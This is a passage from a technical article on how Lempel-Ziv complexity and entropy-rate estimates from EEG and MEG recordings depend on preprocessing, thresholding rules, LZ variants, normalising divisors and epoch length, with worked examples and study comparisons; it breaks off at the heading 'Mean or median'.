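# How Lempel-Ziv complexity and entropy estimates depend on preprocessing and on what is measured

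## How a brain recording becomes a complexity value

Lempel-Ziv complexity (LZ) is the number of distinct patterns in a string of symbols, counted from left to right and usually adjusted for the length of the string. Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv introduced the count in 1976, and their later work on the same idea became the basis of the zip format for compressing files. The more irregular a string is, the more patterns it contains and the less it can be compressed. Neuroscientists apply the count to recordings of brain activity after converting them into strings. *When and how to use Lempel-Ziv complexity*, a methods guide from Information Dynamics, lists early studies of epilepsy from 1998 and of depth of anaesthesia from 2001.

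The complexity value tends to follow a person's state of consciousness. *Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity*, a 2026 review, describes higher complexity in waking and in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the phase of vivid dreaming, than in non-REM sleep, and a further drop from light to deep non-REM stages. Schartner, Seth and colleagues (2015) gave seven volunteers the anaesthetic propofol and found lower LZ in all of them during unconsciousness than during wakeful rest (*Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia*). Values rise under psychedelics. Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2017) found higher values for ketamine and LSD than for placebo, and a weaker rise for psilocybin that did not reach significance in the group as a whole (*Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses*). Liu, Zeng and colleagues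 (2023) measured lower values in patients with severe brain injury than in healthy people (*EEG complexity correlates with residual consciousness level of disorders of consciousness*). The value is less closely linked to experience itself. Aamodt, Nilsen and colleagues (2023) found that LZ did not seem to track whether sleepers were dreaming (*EEG Lempel-Ziv complexity varies with sleep stage*).

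Such a number would be useful to clinicians, who judge awareness after brain injury mainly from behaviour. Liu and colleagues point out that impaired movement, fluctuating arousal and other illnesses can make behavioural tests misleading. A resting recording doesn't require the patient to do anything. An earlier measure, the perturbational complexity index (PCI), had also raised expectations, because in its first application a single cut-off separated every conscious subject from every unconscious one. To compute PCI, researchers stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and calculate how far the electrical response can be compressed. This requires stimulation equipment, whereas LZ of spontaneous activity needs only the recording. In their study of psychedelics, Schartner and colleagues wrote of an "operationally useful one-dimensional scale", with coma and propofol anaesthesia at the bottom,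 wakeful rest and REM sleep higher up, and the psychedelic state above them.

A scale of this kind is useful only if the number depends more on the brain than on the analyst's choices. Montoya, Cifre and colleagues (2026), in *EEG Lempel-Ziv Complexity vis-à-vis Autocorrelation Function*, write that LZ depends strongly on, among other things, correlations over time, spectral content, string length, the rule for making symbols and the signal-to-noise ratio. Analysts set or alter most of these before they count any patterns.

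### What the instruments record

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. It tracks changes within milliseconds, but the signals are only millionths of a volt, and blinks, muscle tension and mains electricity easily obscure them. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors around the head to measure the magnetic fields of the brain's electrical currents. For intracranial EEG, surgeons place electrodes on or inside the brain, usually in patients with epilepsy. Chang, Machnik and colleagues note in *Intracranial EEG Complexity Decreases During Seizures and Sleep* that these recordings capture higher frequencies with less noise.

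Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygenation. It covers the whole brain but typically produces one image every second or so, which leaves only short strings for counting patterns. For that reason, Schartner and colleagues consider EEG and MEG much better suited to this. LZ can still be useful in fMRI. In *Consciousness & Brain Functional Complexity in Propofol Anaesthesia*, it fell as sedation deepened.

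A channel is one signal over time, such as the voltage at one electrode. The sampling rate is the number of measurements per second, in hertz (Hz), so a channel sampled at 250 Hz yields 2,500 numbers in ten seconds. Analysts cut the recording into epochs, typically 2 to 10 seconds long, and compute one complexity value for each.

The power spectrum describes how a signal's variance is distributed over frequencies. Researchers divide it into bands, whose borders vary slightly between laboratories: delta (1 to 4 Hz), theta (4 to 8 Hz), alpha (8 to 13 Hz), beta (13 to 30 Hz) and gamma (30 to 70 Hz). Rhythms such as alpha appear as peaks on a background that falls as frequency rises. The aperiodic slope describes how fast that background falls, with a steeper slope meaning a faster fall. Slow waves grow stronger in deep sleep and under propofol. A signal dominated by slow waves rarely crosses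 any threshold, so its string contains long runs of the same symbol and few distinct patterns. Slope and complexity are therefore hard to separate, and in *Neural complexity and the spectral slope characterize auditory* (2023) they were highly correlated during sleep.

### One recording, step by step

Researchers call the sequence of operations between raw data and result a pipeline. The propofol study is a good example because Schartner and colleagues documented every step. They used recordings from 256 scalp electrodes, sampled at 1,000 Hz, that covered twenty minutes in each of four states: wakeful rest, mild sedation, loss of consciousness and recovery.

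**Artefacts.** The team looked through the recordings, discarded channels and stretches with extreme amplitudes, and joined up what remained. This left 9 to 14 minutes per person and state, about half of the data. Many laboratories add independent component analysis (ICA), which splits a recording into statistically independent components and lets the analyst delete those that come from the eyes, muscles or heart. The analyst has to judge how much data to discard and which components to delete.

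**Filtering and downsampling.** The team removed mains interference at 50 and 100 Hz with a notch filter, then reduced the sampling rate to 250 Hz. Other groups keep a much narrower range of frequencies. In the MEG study, Schartner and colleagues discarded everything above 30 Hz before computing LZ, because muscle activity contaminates the higher frequencies. This also removed any brain activity at those frequencies.

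An EEG voltage is always a difference between two places, so each channel depends on its reference, the electrode or average of electrodes it is measured against. The review *Auditory Evoked Potentials Across Cognitive States* warns that no reference is electrically neutral. Common choices are the mastoids (the bones behind the ears) and the average of all electrodes. The propofol team used a surface Laplacian, which subtracts a weighted sum of the neighbouring electrodes' signals from each electrode's signal, so that each channel more closely reflects the cortex beneath it.

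**Channels and epochs.** An algorithm picked 25 of the 256 electrodes, spread evenly over the head. Ten-second epochs gave about sixty values for each person in each state. Epoch length varies widely in other studies. *Resting‐State Electroencephalogram Complexity Is Associated With Oral Ketamine Treatment Response* used 5-second epochs (1,250 samples), and *Neural complexity EEG biomarkers of rapid and post-rapid ketamine effects* used a single 100-second window (25,000 samples).

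**Binarization** turns each sample into a 1 or 0 according to whether it lies above a threshold. The propofol team used the Hilbert transform to compute the envelope of each channel, meaning its momentary amplitude, and wrote 1 wherever the envelope exceeded its own mean. A 1 in their string therefore marks a moment of strong activity, whether the voltage was positive or negative. Others threshold the voltage at its mean (*Effects of External Stimulation on Psychedelic State Neurodynamics*), the voltage at its median (Liu and colleagues), or the envelope at its median (*Connectome harmonic decomposition tracks the presence of disconnected consciousness during ketamine-induced unresponsiveness*). Sources also disagree on which rule is standard. Information Dynamics describes the mean as the standard threshold, while the sleep study *Caffeine induces age-dependent increases in brain complexity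 and criticality during sleep* treats the median split as standard practice.

**Counting.** For each epoch, the team wrote down the 25 symbols for the first instant, then the 25 for the second, and so on, which made a string of 62,500 digits. Counting the patterns in this interleaved string gives joint LZ, which reflects variety across the head as well as over time. Single-channel LZ treats each channel as a separate string. The count also depends on which of Lempel and Ziv's rules is used to divide the string into patterns, because the 1976 rule (LZ76) and the 1978 rule (LZ78) give different counts for the same string.

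**Normalising and averaging.** Longer strings contain more patterns, so a raw count means little by itself. The propofol team divided each string's count by the count for the same string with its digits randomly shuffled. A value of 1 means the original string is as irregular as the shuffled one. Other groups divide by N/log₂N, where N is the length of the string, which approximates the count for a very long random string. A stricter method divides by the count for an artificial signal with the same power spectrum as the recording but random phases. Averaging over epochs then gives one value per person and state.

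The table sets this pipeline beside two others that produced findings described above.

| Step | Schartner and colleagues, propofol | Schartner and colleagues, psychedelics | Liu and colleagues, brain injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | EEG, 256 electrodes | MEG, 275 sensors | EEG, 62 electrodes |
| Artefacts | Visual inspection | Visual inspection, automatic rule, ICA | Visual inspection, ICA |
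| Frequencies kept | Broadband, minus mains | 1 to 30 Hz | 1 to 45 Hz |
| Final sampling rate | 250 Hz | 600 Hz | 500 Hz |
| Reference or spatial step | Surface Laplacian | Estimated activity at 90 places in the brain | Average of electrodes |
| Epoch | 10 s | 2 s | 10 s, overlapping by half |
| Threshold | Mean of envelope | Mean of envelope | Median of voltage |
| String | 25 channels interleaved | 10 channels interleaved, or each alone | Each channel alone |
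| Divisor | Shuffled string | Shuffled string or random-phase signal | Theoretical maximum |

Researchers also choose the order of the steps. *Variability in Preprocessing and Analysis of the Error‐Related Negativity* (Paul, Paping and Wacker, 2026) reviewed 202 EEG studies of a single brain response, the voltage dip that follows a mistake, and found 86 different orderings of just five preprocessing steps. Some reorderings don't change the result. For example, filtering and subtracting the average of all electrodes are both linear, so either can come first. If the median is subtracted instead, as in *Irreversible functional network deformation induced by preprocessing scheme order*, the order affects the result.

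### Changed values and changed conclusions

Processing choices routinely change the value of LZ, and this need not matter. Whether a finding stands depends on whether those choices also change the conclusion that a researcher draws from comparing values.

Published values differ too much between laboratories for a shared cut-off to be possible. In the propofol study, every state, including unconsciousness, scored within 25% of the ceiling set by random strings, or roughly 0.75 and above. The healthy, awake controls of Liu and colleagues averaged 0.395. Anaesthetised volunteers in Liège thus scored nearly twice as high as alert people in Beijing. The two pipelines differ in almost every row of the table, and no one can tell from the published averages which difference is responsible. Within each study, however, the less conscious group had lower values.

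Schartner and colleagues also tried 5 to 100 electrodes and epochs from 0.2 to 20 seconds, and the contrast between waking and unconsciousness stayed broadly the same. One volunteer was an exception, with significantly higher waking values only for epochs of two seconds or more. This is good evidence that the contrast is robust to electrode count and epoch length, but much weaker evidence for a universal cut-off, since the team set theirs after seeing the values of only seven people.

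In the patient study, Liu and colleagues analysed the same recordings twice, once with the median threshold and once with a rule that replaces each run of three samples with a symbol for their rank order. The average complexity for healthy people was 0.395 with the median threshold and 0.913 with rank order. Both methods separated healthy people from patients in a minimally conscious state, who show slight but definite signs of awareness. Only rank order significantly separated those patients from patients with unresponsive wakefulness, who open their eyes but show no such signs (p = 0.001, compared with 0.355 for the median threshold).

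Those p-values make the two rules look more different than they are. Judging by the reported means and spreads, the patient groups differed by about 1.0 standard deviation with the median threshold and about 1.4 with rank order. With 14 patients in one group and 11 in the other, a modest difference in sensitivity can determine whether a result is significant.

Filters can have the same effect. *State-Dependent and Bandwidth-Specific Effects of Ketamine and Propofol on Electroencephalographic Complexity* found that propofol lowered broadband LZ over both frontal and parietal cortex in rats. When the researchers kept only frequencies from 0.5 to 55 Hz, the parietal drop remained, but the frontal difference was no longer significant. A laboratory that recorded only over frontal cortex could therefore have reported a drop or no significant difference, depending on its filter.

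Two larger projects have tested this distinction on other EEG measures. The final report on Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *EEGManyPipelines* describes 168 teams' analyses of one dataset from a memory experiment. No two pipelines were identical and effect sizes differed notably, but on average 76.9% of teams agreed on whether the data confirmed a hypothesis about the brain's response to events. In *Same Brain, Different Prediction*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to classify EEG recordings, then ran the same recordings through 128 combinations of seven preprocessing choices. When the network had to tell four imagined movements apart, which it did with only 37.6% accuracy, an average of 42.4% of its classifications changed. When it classified sleep stages, with 85.6% accuracy, an average of 9.6% changed. If LZ behaves similarly, the contrast between waking and deep anaesthesia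 should withstand most reasonable pipelines, and the choice of pipeline is most likely to determine the result when comparing two groups of brain-injured patients.

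## Entropy rate and the length of the record

For very long strings, a normalised pattern count equals the entropy rate of the process that produced the string. An epoch of EEG is too short to reach this limit. The resulting error depends on the number of samples in the epoch and on the kind of signal, and dividing by a standard value removes only part of it.

### Entropy, entropy rate and Kolmogorov complexity

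Entropy measures the uncertainty about a symbol for someone who knows only how often each symbol occurs. If a share p of the symbols are ones, the entropy in bits per symbol is

H₀ = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit when zeros and ones are equally common and 0.34 bits when one symbol in sixteen is a one.

The strings 01010101 and 01110010 both contain four zeros and four ones, so both have an entropy of 1 bit per symbol. The entropy formula ignores the order of the symbols, even though the alternation in 01010101 makes it easy to predict how the string continues and 01110010 has no obvious rule.

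The entropy rate captures this difference. It is the average uncertainty about the next symbol once all earlier symbols are known. *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation* (Aragón-Pérez, Mesa-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) derives it from how much each additional symbol adds to the entropy of a block of symbols. If 0101… continues forever, only two blocks of any given length can occur, one starting with 0 and one with 1. The block entropy is therefore 1 bit at every length, so additional symbols add nothing and the entropy rate is 0. For a fair coin, each additional symbol adds 1 bit. The eight symbols 01110010 are too few to determine the entropy rate of their source, because they could come from a coin or from a longer repeating cycle.

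The entropy rate can in principle be calculated from the frequencies of all possible blocks, but the number of possible blocks grows too fast with block length for this to work. There are 2³⁰ binary blocks of length 30, about a billion (Gao, Kontoyiannis and Bienenstock, 2008, *Estimating the Entropy of Binary Time Series*). LZ avoids this problem because it searches only for repetitions that occur in the data.

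Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string. It applies to a single string and needs no probabilities, but no algorithm can compute it for every string. It can be low when LZ is high, as with the binary digits of π. A short program prints these digits, but Estevez-Rams, Lora Serrano and colleagues (2013) found in *On the non-randomness of maximum Lempel Ziv complexity sequences of finite size* that beyond about 1,000 digits their LZ was indistinguishable from that of random strings.

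Ruffini (2017), in *Lempel-Ziv complexity reference*, treats LZ as an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity that can be loose, as with π. But Information Dynamics calls comparisons of this kind essentially meaningless for finite strings, because Kolmogorov complexity also depends, by an unbounded amount, on the machine that runs the program. Interpreting LZ as an estimate of entropy rate has a practical advantage, because researchers can generate strings with a known entropy rate and check how close LZ comes to it.

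### LZ76, LZ78 and LZW

Lempel and Ziv defined their 1976 measure as the number of steps needed to build a string by copying earlier parts of it. Each step copies the longest stretch that has already occurred and then adds one symbol. Take the string 0001101001000101:

- The opening 0 is new and forms the first pattern.
- The next two zeros repeat what came before, since a copy may overlap the stretch that it continues. The 1 after them makes 001, which is new.
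- The following 1 has occurred, but 10 has not.
- Next, 10 has now occurred, but 100 has not.
- After that, 100 has occurred, but 1000 has not.
- The remaining 101 has occurred before, and the string ends there. LZ76 counts this incomplete last pattern too.

The count is 6. Ziv and Lempel (1978), in *Compression of individual sequences via variable-rate coding*, introduced a different rule, now called LZ78. It keeps a dictionary of the patterns cut so far, and each new pattern is the shortest upcoming stretch of the sequence that isn't in the dictionary. For example, 00 counts as a new pattern when the dictionary contains only 0.

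LZW, a later variant used in Ruffini's code, starts with 0 and 1 in the dictionary. At each step, it cuts off the longest word that is in the dictionary and stores that word together with the next symbol as a new entry. The next piece starts with that same symbol, so pieces can repeat.

| Rule | How it divides 0001101001000101 | Pieces | Divided by N/log₂N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LZ76 | 0 · 001 · 10 · 100 · 1000 · 101 | 6 | 1.5 |
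| LZ78 | 0 · 00 · 1 · 10 · 100 · 1000 · 101 | 7 | 1.75 |
| LZW | 0 · 00 · 1 · 1 · 0 · 10 · 01 · 00 · 010 · 1 | 10 | 2.5 |

The gap between the rules can be much larger for regular signals. In one version of a Python notebook, *Short study of the Lempel-Ziv complexity*, the function "lempel_ziv_complexity" follows the LZ78 rule and finds seven patterns in 1010101010101010. Another version, *Short study of the Lempel Ziv complexity*, follows LZ76 and finds three: 1, 0, and a copy that runs to the end. If the alternation continues for 2,500 symbols, the length of a ten-second epoch at 250 Hz, LZ76 still finds three patterns, while LZ78 finds 99. Divided by N/log₂N, these counts become 0.01 and 0.45, compared with a true entropy rate of 0.

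With suitable scaling, all the rules eventually approach the entropy rate. Information Dynamics reports, from experience, that LZ76 converges fastest, which is consistent with this example. A paper that names only "Lempel-Ziv complexity" therefore omits information readers need to compare its values with others. The divisor matters just as much. According to the release notes of the MATLAB program *calc_lz_complexity*, version 1.2.0 replaced division by N with division by N/log₂N, which multiplies the result for a 2,500-symbol string by about 11.

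### Why the count approaches the entropy rate

Suppose that n symbols of a string have gone by. How long a stretch, starting from here, has already occurred among them? In a source with entropy rate h, a typical stretch of length L has a probability of about 2^(−hL), so it turns up about once in 2^(hL) symbols. The longest stretch that has probably occurred is the one for which 2^(hL) equals n, which gives

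L ≈ log₂n / h

Patterns are long when the entropy rate h is low, and they lengthen as the string grows. If patterns in a string of N symbols are about log₂N / h long, there are about hN/log₂N of them. Dividing this count by N/log₂N gives about h.

Ziv proved in 1978 that this holds exactly in the limit of infinite length. The proof requires a source that is stationary, meaning that its statistics don't change over time, and ergodic, meaning that one long string shows the same pattern frequencies as any other from that source.

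The divisor N/log₂N is a limit for long strings, and 16 symbols is too short for it to be accurate. In a random string, it corresponds to patterns log₂N symbols long, which is 4 symbols when N is 16. The patterns in the LZ76 example average only 2.7 symbols, because the early ones have almost nothing to copy from. The string therefore contains 6 patterns instead of 4, which gives a normalized complexity of 1.5.

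N/log₂N is thus a limiting value and not a maximum, although papers often present it as one. *Individual stability of single-channel EEG measures over one year in healthy adults* describes it as a normalisation that keeps values between 0 and 1 for segments of 4,096 samples. The bound that Lempel and Ziv proved is looser. It divides N/log₂N by 1 − ε, where

ε = 2(1 + log₂log₂(2N)) / log₂N

For 2,500 symbols, ε is 0.82, so the proven upper bound is about 5.5 times N/log₂N. Below about 360 symbols, ε exceeds 1 and the formula gives no upper bound. Estevez-Rams and colleagues calculate that ε falls to 0.1 only at about 4 × 10⁵⁰ symbols.

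They also showed that some strings have a higher LZ than random strings of the same length. A simple procedure produces them by going through all possible patterns in order, shortest first, and adding each one that counts as new. At 100,000 symbols, a fair-coin sequence had 88% as many patterns as a string built this way. A normalised value above 1 therefore doesn't indicate a programming error or a signal that is more random than a random sequence.

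### How far finite records lie from the limit

A two-state Markov chain makes a good test, because its entropy rate has a simple formula. The chain produces a string of zeros and ones in which each symbol depends only on the one before. If the correlation between neighbouring symbols is ρ, the chain repeats its last symbol with probability (1 + ρ)/2 and switches with probability (1 − ρ)/2. Anyone who knows the last symbol faces the same uncertainty as with a biased coin, so the entropy rate is

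h = H₂((1 − ρ)/2), where H₂(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

The entropy rate is 1 bit per symbol for ρ = 0, 0.72 for ρ = 0.6, 0.29 for ρ = 0.9 and 0.17 for ρ = 0.95. Zeros and ones are equally common at each of these values, so the entropy of single symbols stays at 1 bit.

Montoya and colleagues generated 64 strings at each correlation they tested, from 0.6 to 0.95. Normalised LZ76 rose and fell with the entropy rate but always lay above it, which they attribute to finite length. Aragón-Pérez and colleagues tested a symmetric two-state source and two sources with more complicated memory, at lengths from 256 to 500,000 symbols. LZ followed the general course of the true entropy rate even at 256 symbols, and the error shrank with length. However, they rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1 before plotting it against the true one, so the match at 256 symbols shows that LZ ranks the settings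 of one source correctly but is little evidence that the values themselves are right.

Estevez-Rams and colleagues published unscaled values for strings of 100,000 symbols, averaging each value over 50 strings. That length corresponds to nearly seven minutes of one EEG channel at 250 Hz. Their sources included coins with different biases, a two-state chain with unequal switching probabilities, and the logistic map, a short formula that produces an erratic sequence by computing each number from the one before.

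| Source | True entropy rate | LZ76 divided by N/log₂N | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 1.017 | +2% |
| Two-state chain | 0.767 | 0.783 | +2% |
| Logistic map, r = 1.8 | 0.583 | 0.641 | +10% |
| Coin with one 1 in 16 | 0.337 | 0.323 | −4% |
| Logistic map, r = 1.7499 | 0.260 | 0.292 | +12% |
| Coin with one 1 in 64 | 0.116 | 0.106 | −9% |

Estimates from finite strings can be too high or too low, and the size of the error also varies. One reason is that short early patterns raise the pattern count, while the extra symbol that LZ76 adds to each copied stretch makes patterns longer and lowers the count. Which effect is larger depends on the source.

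Longer records reduce bias only slowly. Gao and colleagues studied estimators that average the lengths of repeated stretches, which are closely related to the LZ count, and found that their bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/log n. On that basis, going from 500 to 2,500 symbols removes only about a fifth of the bias. Halving the bias of a 2,500-symbol epoch would take 2,500² symbols, or about seven hours of recording at 250 Hz. Random scatter shrinks much faster, and in their simulations bias was the main source of error for every method. Averaging sixty epochs, as in the propofol study, therefore reduces the scatter but not the bias.

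In the same simulations, the most accurate estimator was context-tree weighting, which averages over many possible models of how each symbol depends on earlier ones. For sources with limited memory, its bias shrinks in proportion to log n/n. Methods that fit a model to the continuous signal can also work with shorter records.

A short record is more of a problem when the alphabet is large. *Mixing Bandt-Pompe and Lempel-Ziv approaches* (2013) warns that when a string is short relative to its alphabet, the count is likely to be close to the number of symbols in the string, unless the signal is very simple, such as constant or periodic. In *Measures of Entropy and Complexity in altered states of consciousness*, Mateos, Guevara Erra and colleagues (2017) used rank-order symbols for runs of three to six samples, which gives between 6 and 720 possible symbols. They analysed seizures in one-second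 windows of 625 samples, so with runs of six there were more possible symbols than samples in the window. Smooth signals use only some of the possible orders, so the count may still respond to changes in the signal, but it can't be a good estimate of the entropy rate.

### What each divisor removes

Most EEG studies divide Lempel-Ziv complexity by N/log₂N and assume this corrects for length. *Meditation induces shifts in neural oscillations, brain complexity, and critical dynamics*, an MEG study, and *Caffeine induces age-dependent increases in brain complexity and criticality during sleep* both give the influence of signal length as their reason for this step. The division removes the main effect, which is that longer strings contain more patterns. The errors in the table above remain, since those values were already normalised this way.

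Dividing by the count for a shuffled string also removes any effect of the balance between zeros and ones, because shuffling leaves the number of ones unchanged. The result therefore reflects only the order of the symbols. Ruffini shows that for long strings it is the ratio of entropy rate to ordinary entropy, h/H₀.

For the coin that lands on 1 once in sixteen throws, the two divisors give very different values, both correct. Dividing the Lempel-Ziv complexity by N/log₂N gives 0.32, close to the coin's entropy rate, which is low because ones are rare. Dividing by the complexity of a shuffled copy of the string gives about 1, because the order was already random.

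Researchers can also use the entropy directly by dividing by N·H₀/log₂N, which approaches the same ratio as shuffling without random draws. Shuffling has the advantage of correcting for the error that a random string of the same finite length would have. It can't correct for the error of a structured string, which may be several times larger, as with the logistic map.

If the threshold is the median, zeros and ones are equally common, H₀ is 1, and all three divisors give similar results. If the threshold is the mean, the share of ones can differ between waking and sleep, and the divisor determines whether that difference affects the result. Ruffini suggests reporting the LZ compression ratio and the entropy separately, so readers can combine them if they wish. Dividing by the value for a phase-randomised signal also removes the effect of the power spectrum.

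Estevez-Rams and colleagues propose dividing by the complexity of the high-complexity strings that their procedure generates, which guarantees a value between 0 and 1. This made the estimates more accurate for the logistic map, where the error at r = 1.8 fell from 10% to 5%, but less accurate for the coins, where the values were 12 to 21% too low.

### Comparing 2-second and 10-second epochs

The relevant length is the number of symbols. At 250 Hz, each channel gives 500 symbols in 2 seconds and 2,500 in 10 seconds. For joint LZ, the length is that count times the number of channels. Changing the sampling rate changes the number of symbols, but it also alters the string in other ways, so equal counts at different rates don't make values comparable.

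Raw counts from epochs of different lengths are not comparable, even when expressed per second of recording. Aragón-Pérez and colleagues prove that joining two strings can't produce more patterns than the two contain separately. Five 2-second epochs thus yield at least as many patterns in total as the same ten seconds analyzed in one piece, since the search for repetitions restarts with each epoch.

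Normalised values are comparable across lengths if the signal is close to random, because the complexity of a random string stays near N/log₂N over a wide range of lengths. Brain signals are more regular, and the normalised value of a regular signal falls as the record gets longer. For example, the normalised LZ76 value of an alternating string is 0.054 for 500 symbols and 0.014 for 2,500. No single correction factor can remove this dependence on length, because random and alternating strings would need different ones.

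The safe approach is to recompute complexity from the original recordings, cutting the 10-second epochs into 2-second ones and applying the same pipeline to both datasets. Ruffini advises keeping string length constant and as long as possible. If only published averages are available, readers can compare the direction of an effect across studies, but not the values or the size of the difference. Mateos and colleagues used one-second windows for seizures and whole recordings of 2 to 4 minutes for sleep. Complexity fell in both seizures and deep sleep, but readers can't tell from the values which fell further.

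Using the same number of symbols for waking and sleeping epochs does not necessarily cancel the bias when one value is subtracted from the other, because the bias can differ between sources even at equal length. For example, the true entropy rates of two simulated sources, the coin with one 1 in 16 and the logistic map at r = 1.7499, differ by 0.078. Estimates from strings of equal length, made with the same rule and the same divisor, differ by 0.031, which is about 60% less. Errors of this size could reverse the order of two sources whose true rates were closer together.

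Waking and sleeping EEG differ in regularity, which affects the bias. A difference in LZ between them therefore combines a difference in entropy rate with a difference in estimation error. The difference in error is hard to estimate in real recordings because nobody knows the true entropy rate of a brain signal.

Record length matters less when contrasts are large. *Lempel-Ziv Parsing of Messages from Digram Sources* (1991) concluded that, even without extremely long strings, pattern counts can distinguish binary sources in which each symbol depends on the previous one. *The Lempel-Ziv Algorithm and Message Complexity* (1992) found that short strings give a useful indication of complexity, although they deviate noticeably from the theory for long strings. Similarly, in the propofol study, the contrast between waking and unconsciousness depended little on epoch length.

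Small differences between groups need more care. Repeating the comparison at several epoch lengths, within the range where the signal is reasonably stable, is a better check than using the longest possible epoch. If the difference keeps shrinking as epochs lengthen, estimation error may account for part of it. The longest epoch can be a poor choice because the entropy-rate interpretation assumes that the signal's statistics stay constant, which becomes less plausible as an epoch grows to include changes in arousal or sleep stage.

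## Turning a continuous signal into symbols

Binarization reduces each voltage in an EEG channel to a single bit. The analyst must choose which quantity to compare with a threshold and where to set that threshold. These choices affect the string in different ways, though papers often describe both in one sentence. Montoya and colleagues generated binary strings directly for their simulations, so their results don't include any error from converting voltages.

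### What a threshold keeps and discards

A binary string records when the signal crosses the threshold, to within one sample, but not how far the signal moves from the threshold between crossings. If every voltage in an epoch doubles, the mean and the median double too, so a string made with either as the threshold stays the same. With a median threshold, the string also stays the same under any distortion that preserves the order of the values, such as an amplifier compressing large voltages.

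Aboy, Hornero and colleagues (2006), in *Interpretation of the Lempel-Ziv Complexity Measure*, tested these properties on simulated signals, using a median threshold and ten-second windows. White noise, in which every sample is independent of the others, scored about 1 at four levels of power. Gaussian and uniform noise also scored the same. Both results follow from the median threshold, because half of all samples lie above the median whatever their distribution, so independent samples always give the equivalent of coin tosses. Noise restricted to part of the frequency range scored about 0.8 or 0.5, depending on how much of the range was left, and periodic signals scored about 0.05. They concluded that LZ mainly measures bandwidth, the width of the range of frequencies in a signal.

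They also reported that LZ did not respond to harmonics, which are components at multiples of a signal's basic frequency, or to variations in the amplitude of a chirp, a tone of rising frequency. Balasubramanian, Prabhu and Nagaraj (2013), in *Comment on 'Interpretation of the Lempel-Ziv Complexity Measure'*, objected that the test signals made any other result impossible. The signals with added harmonics crossed the median at the same moments as a pure sine wave, so they all produced the same string. Varying the chirp's amplitude also left its string unchanged, because multiplying a signal by a positive factor never changes its sign.

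Balasubramanian and colleagues then used the same numbers of harmonics but different amplitudes, so that the harmonics did change the string, and LZ rose with the number of harmonics. LZ was also higher for a chirp whose amplitude they varied so that the string changed. They disputed a third finding, that LZ rises with the frequency of a sine wave. In their tests it rose between 0.1 and 1 Hz but showed no clear trend between 5 and 50 Hz. They caution that LZ depends on the threshold, the sampling period and the length of the record. An unchanged LZ can therefore mean that the signal is as regular as before, or that it changed only away from the threshold.

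This matters for EEG because slow waves are usually much larger than fast rhythms. Suppose a channel contains a 1 Hz slow wave of 50 microvolts and a 20 Hz ripple of 5 microvolts, and the threshold is zero. The ripple can affect a symbol only while the slow wave is within 5 microvolts of zero, which is about 6% of the time.

Ibáñez-Molina, Iglesias-Parro and colleagues (2015), in *Multiscale Lempel–Ziv complexity for EEG measures*, showed that LZ with a median threshold misses the rapid rhythms of the EEG. They replaced the single binarization with several at different scales, which better described simulated signals and recordings with eyes open and closed. A threshold that follows the slow wave, such as the median of a short moving window, captures the rapid rhythms because they can cross it at any time. In *EEG Multiscale Complexity in Schizophrenia During Picture Naming* (2018), Ibáñez-Molina,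 Lozano and colleagues computed both the classical and the multiscale measure.

The single threshold is still common. *Neural complexity is a common denominator of human consciousness* uses the median, though it acknowledges that a mean or median threshold may bias LZ towards low frequencies. An earlier paper by the same authors used a multiscale version of LZ for this reason.

### Voltage or Hilbert amplitude

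The alternative to thresholding the voltage is to threshold its Hilbert amplitude, the envelope that Schartner and colleagues used in the propofol study. The Hilbert transform shifts every frequency component of a signal x by a quarter of a cycle, which gives a second signal y. The amplitude at each moment is

a = √(x² + y²)

The analytic signal combines x and y into one complex number, and a is its absolute value. For a rhythm that grows and fades, a follows the height of the peaks and stays high while the voltage passes through zero.

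Schartner and colleagues contrast their threshold with the one in the original work on PCI, which depended on activity before the stimulus. A resting recording has no such baseline. With a baseline threshold, a stronger response puts more ones in the string. If the threshold is computed from the same epoch it is applied to, an overall change in signal strength does not affect the string.

A pure sine wave shows how different the voltage and the amplitude are. In ten seconds of a 10 Hz sine sampled at 250 Hz, each cycle lasts 25 samples, so thresholding the voltage at its mean gives alternating runs of 12 and 13 equal symbols. LZ76 finds four patterns in the 2,500 symbols, and dividing that count by N/log₂N gives 0.018, a sensible value for a completely regular signal.

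The amplitude of the same sine is constant, because sin² + cos² = 1. Every sample therefore equals the mean, and the rule gives them all the same symbol. In a computer, the calculated amplitudes differ from the mean by rounding errors in about the sixteenth digit, and these errors determine the string. If the errors are irregular, a perfectly regular signal can receive a high complexity value.

If the frequency is 10.05 Hz instead, the epoch ends halfway through a cycle. The usual algorithm for the Hilbert transform treats the epoch as a loop, joining its end to its beginning. The mismatch where they join distorts the amplitude, most strongly near the two ends, and the string follows this distortion. The string does not contain the 10 Hz rhythm in either case.

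No brain signal is a pure sine, but the same problem affects signals that are close to one. When a signal consists of two sine waves with amplitudes A and B and frequencies f₁ and f₂, its Hilbert amplitude is

a(t) = √(A² + B² + 2AB cos(2π(f₂ − f₁)t))

When a signal combines two frequencies, its amplitude rises and falls at the difference between them. If a strong 10 Hz rhythm is mixed with an 11 Hz component one hundredth its size, the amplitude crosses its mean twice a second. The weak component then determines every symbol, and the string is as regular as a 1 Hz wave.

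For the slow wave with a ripple, the amplitude varies at 19 Hz, so thresholding the amplitude gives a string that follows the ripple almost all the time. Thresholding the voltage gave a string that followed the slow wave, so the two rules can respond to different parts of the same recording. The contrast is less extreme in real EEG, where slow activity covers a range of frequencies and its amplitude varies too. Still, a study that thresholds the voltage and one that thresholds the amplitude measure different properties, even if both papers call the result Lempel-Ziv complexity.

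Descriptions of the method can leave this choice unclear. *Neural complexity EEG biomarkers of rapid and post-rapid ketamine effects* describes data that were "Hilbert transformed" and compared with "the mean of the rectified signal". If the rectified signal is the Hilbert amplitude, this is the same rule as in the propofol study. But rectifying usually means taking the absolute value of the voltage, and for Gaussian noise the mean absolute voltage is 64% of the mean Hilbert amplitude. With this lower threshold, 73% of the amplitude symbols would be ones instead of 46%.

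### Mean or median

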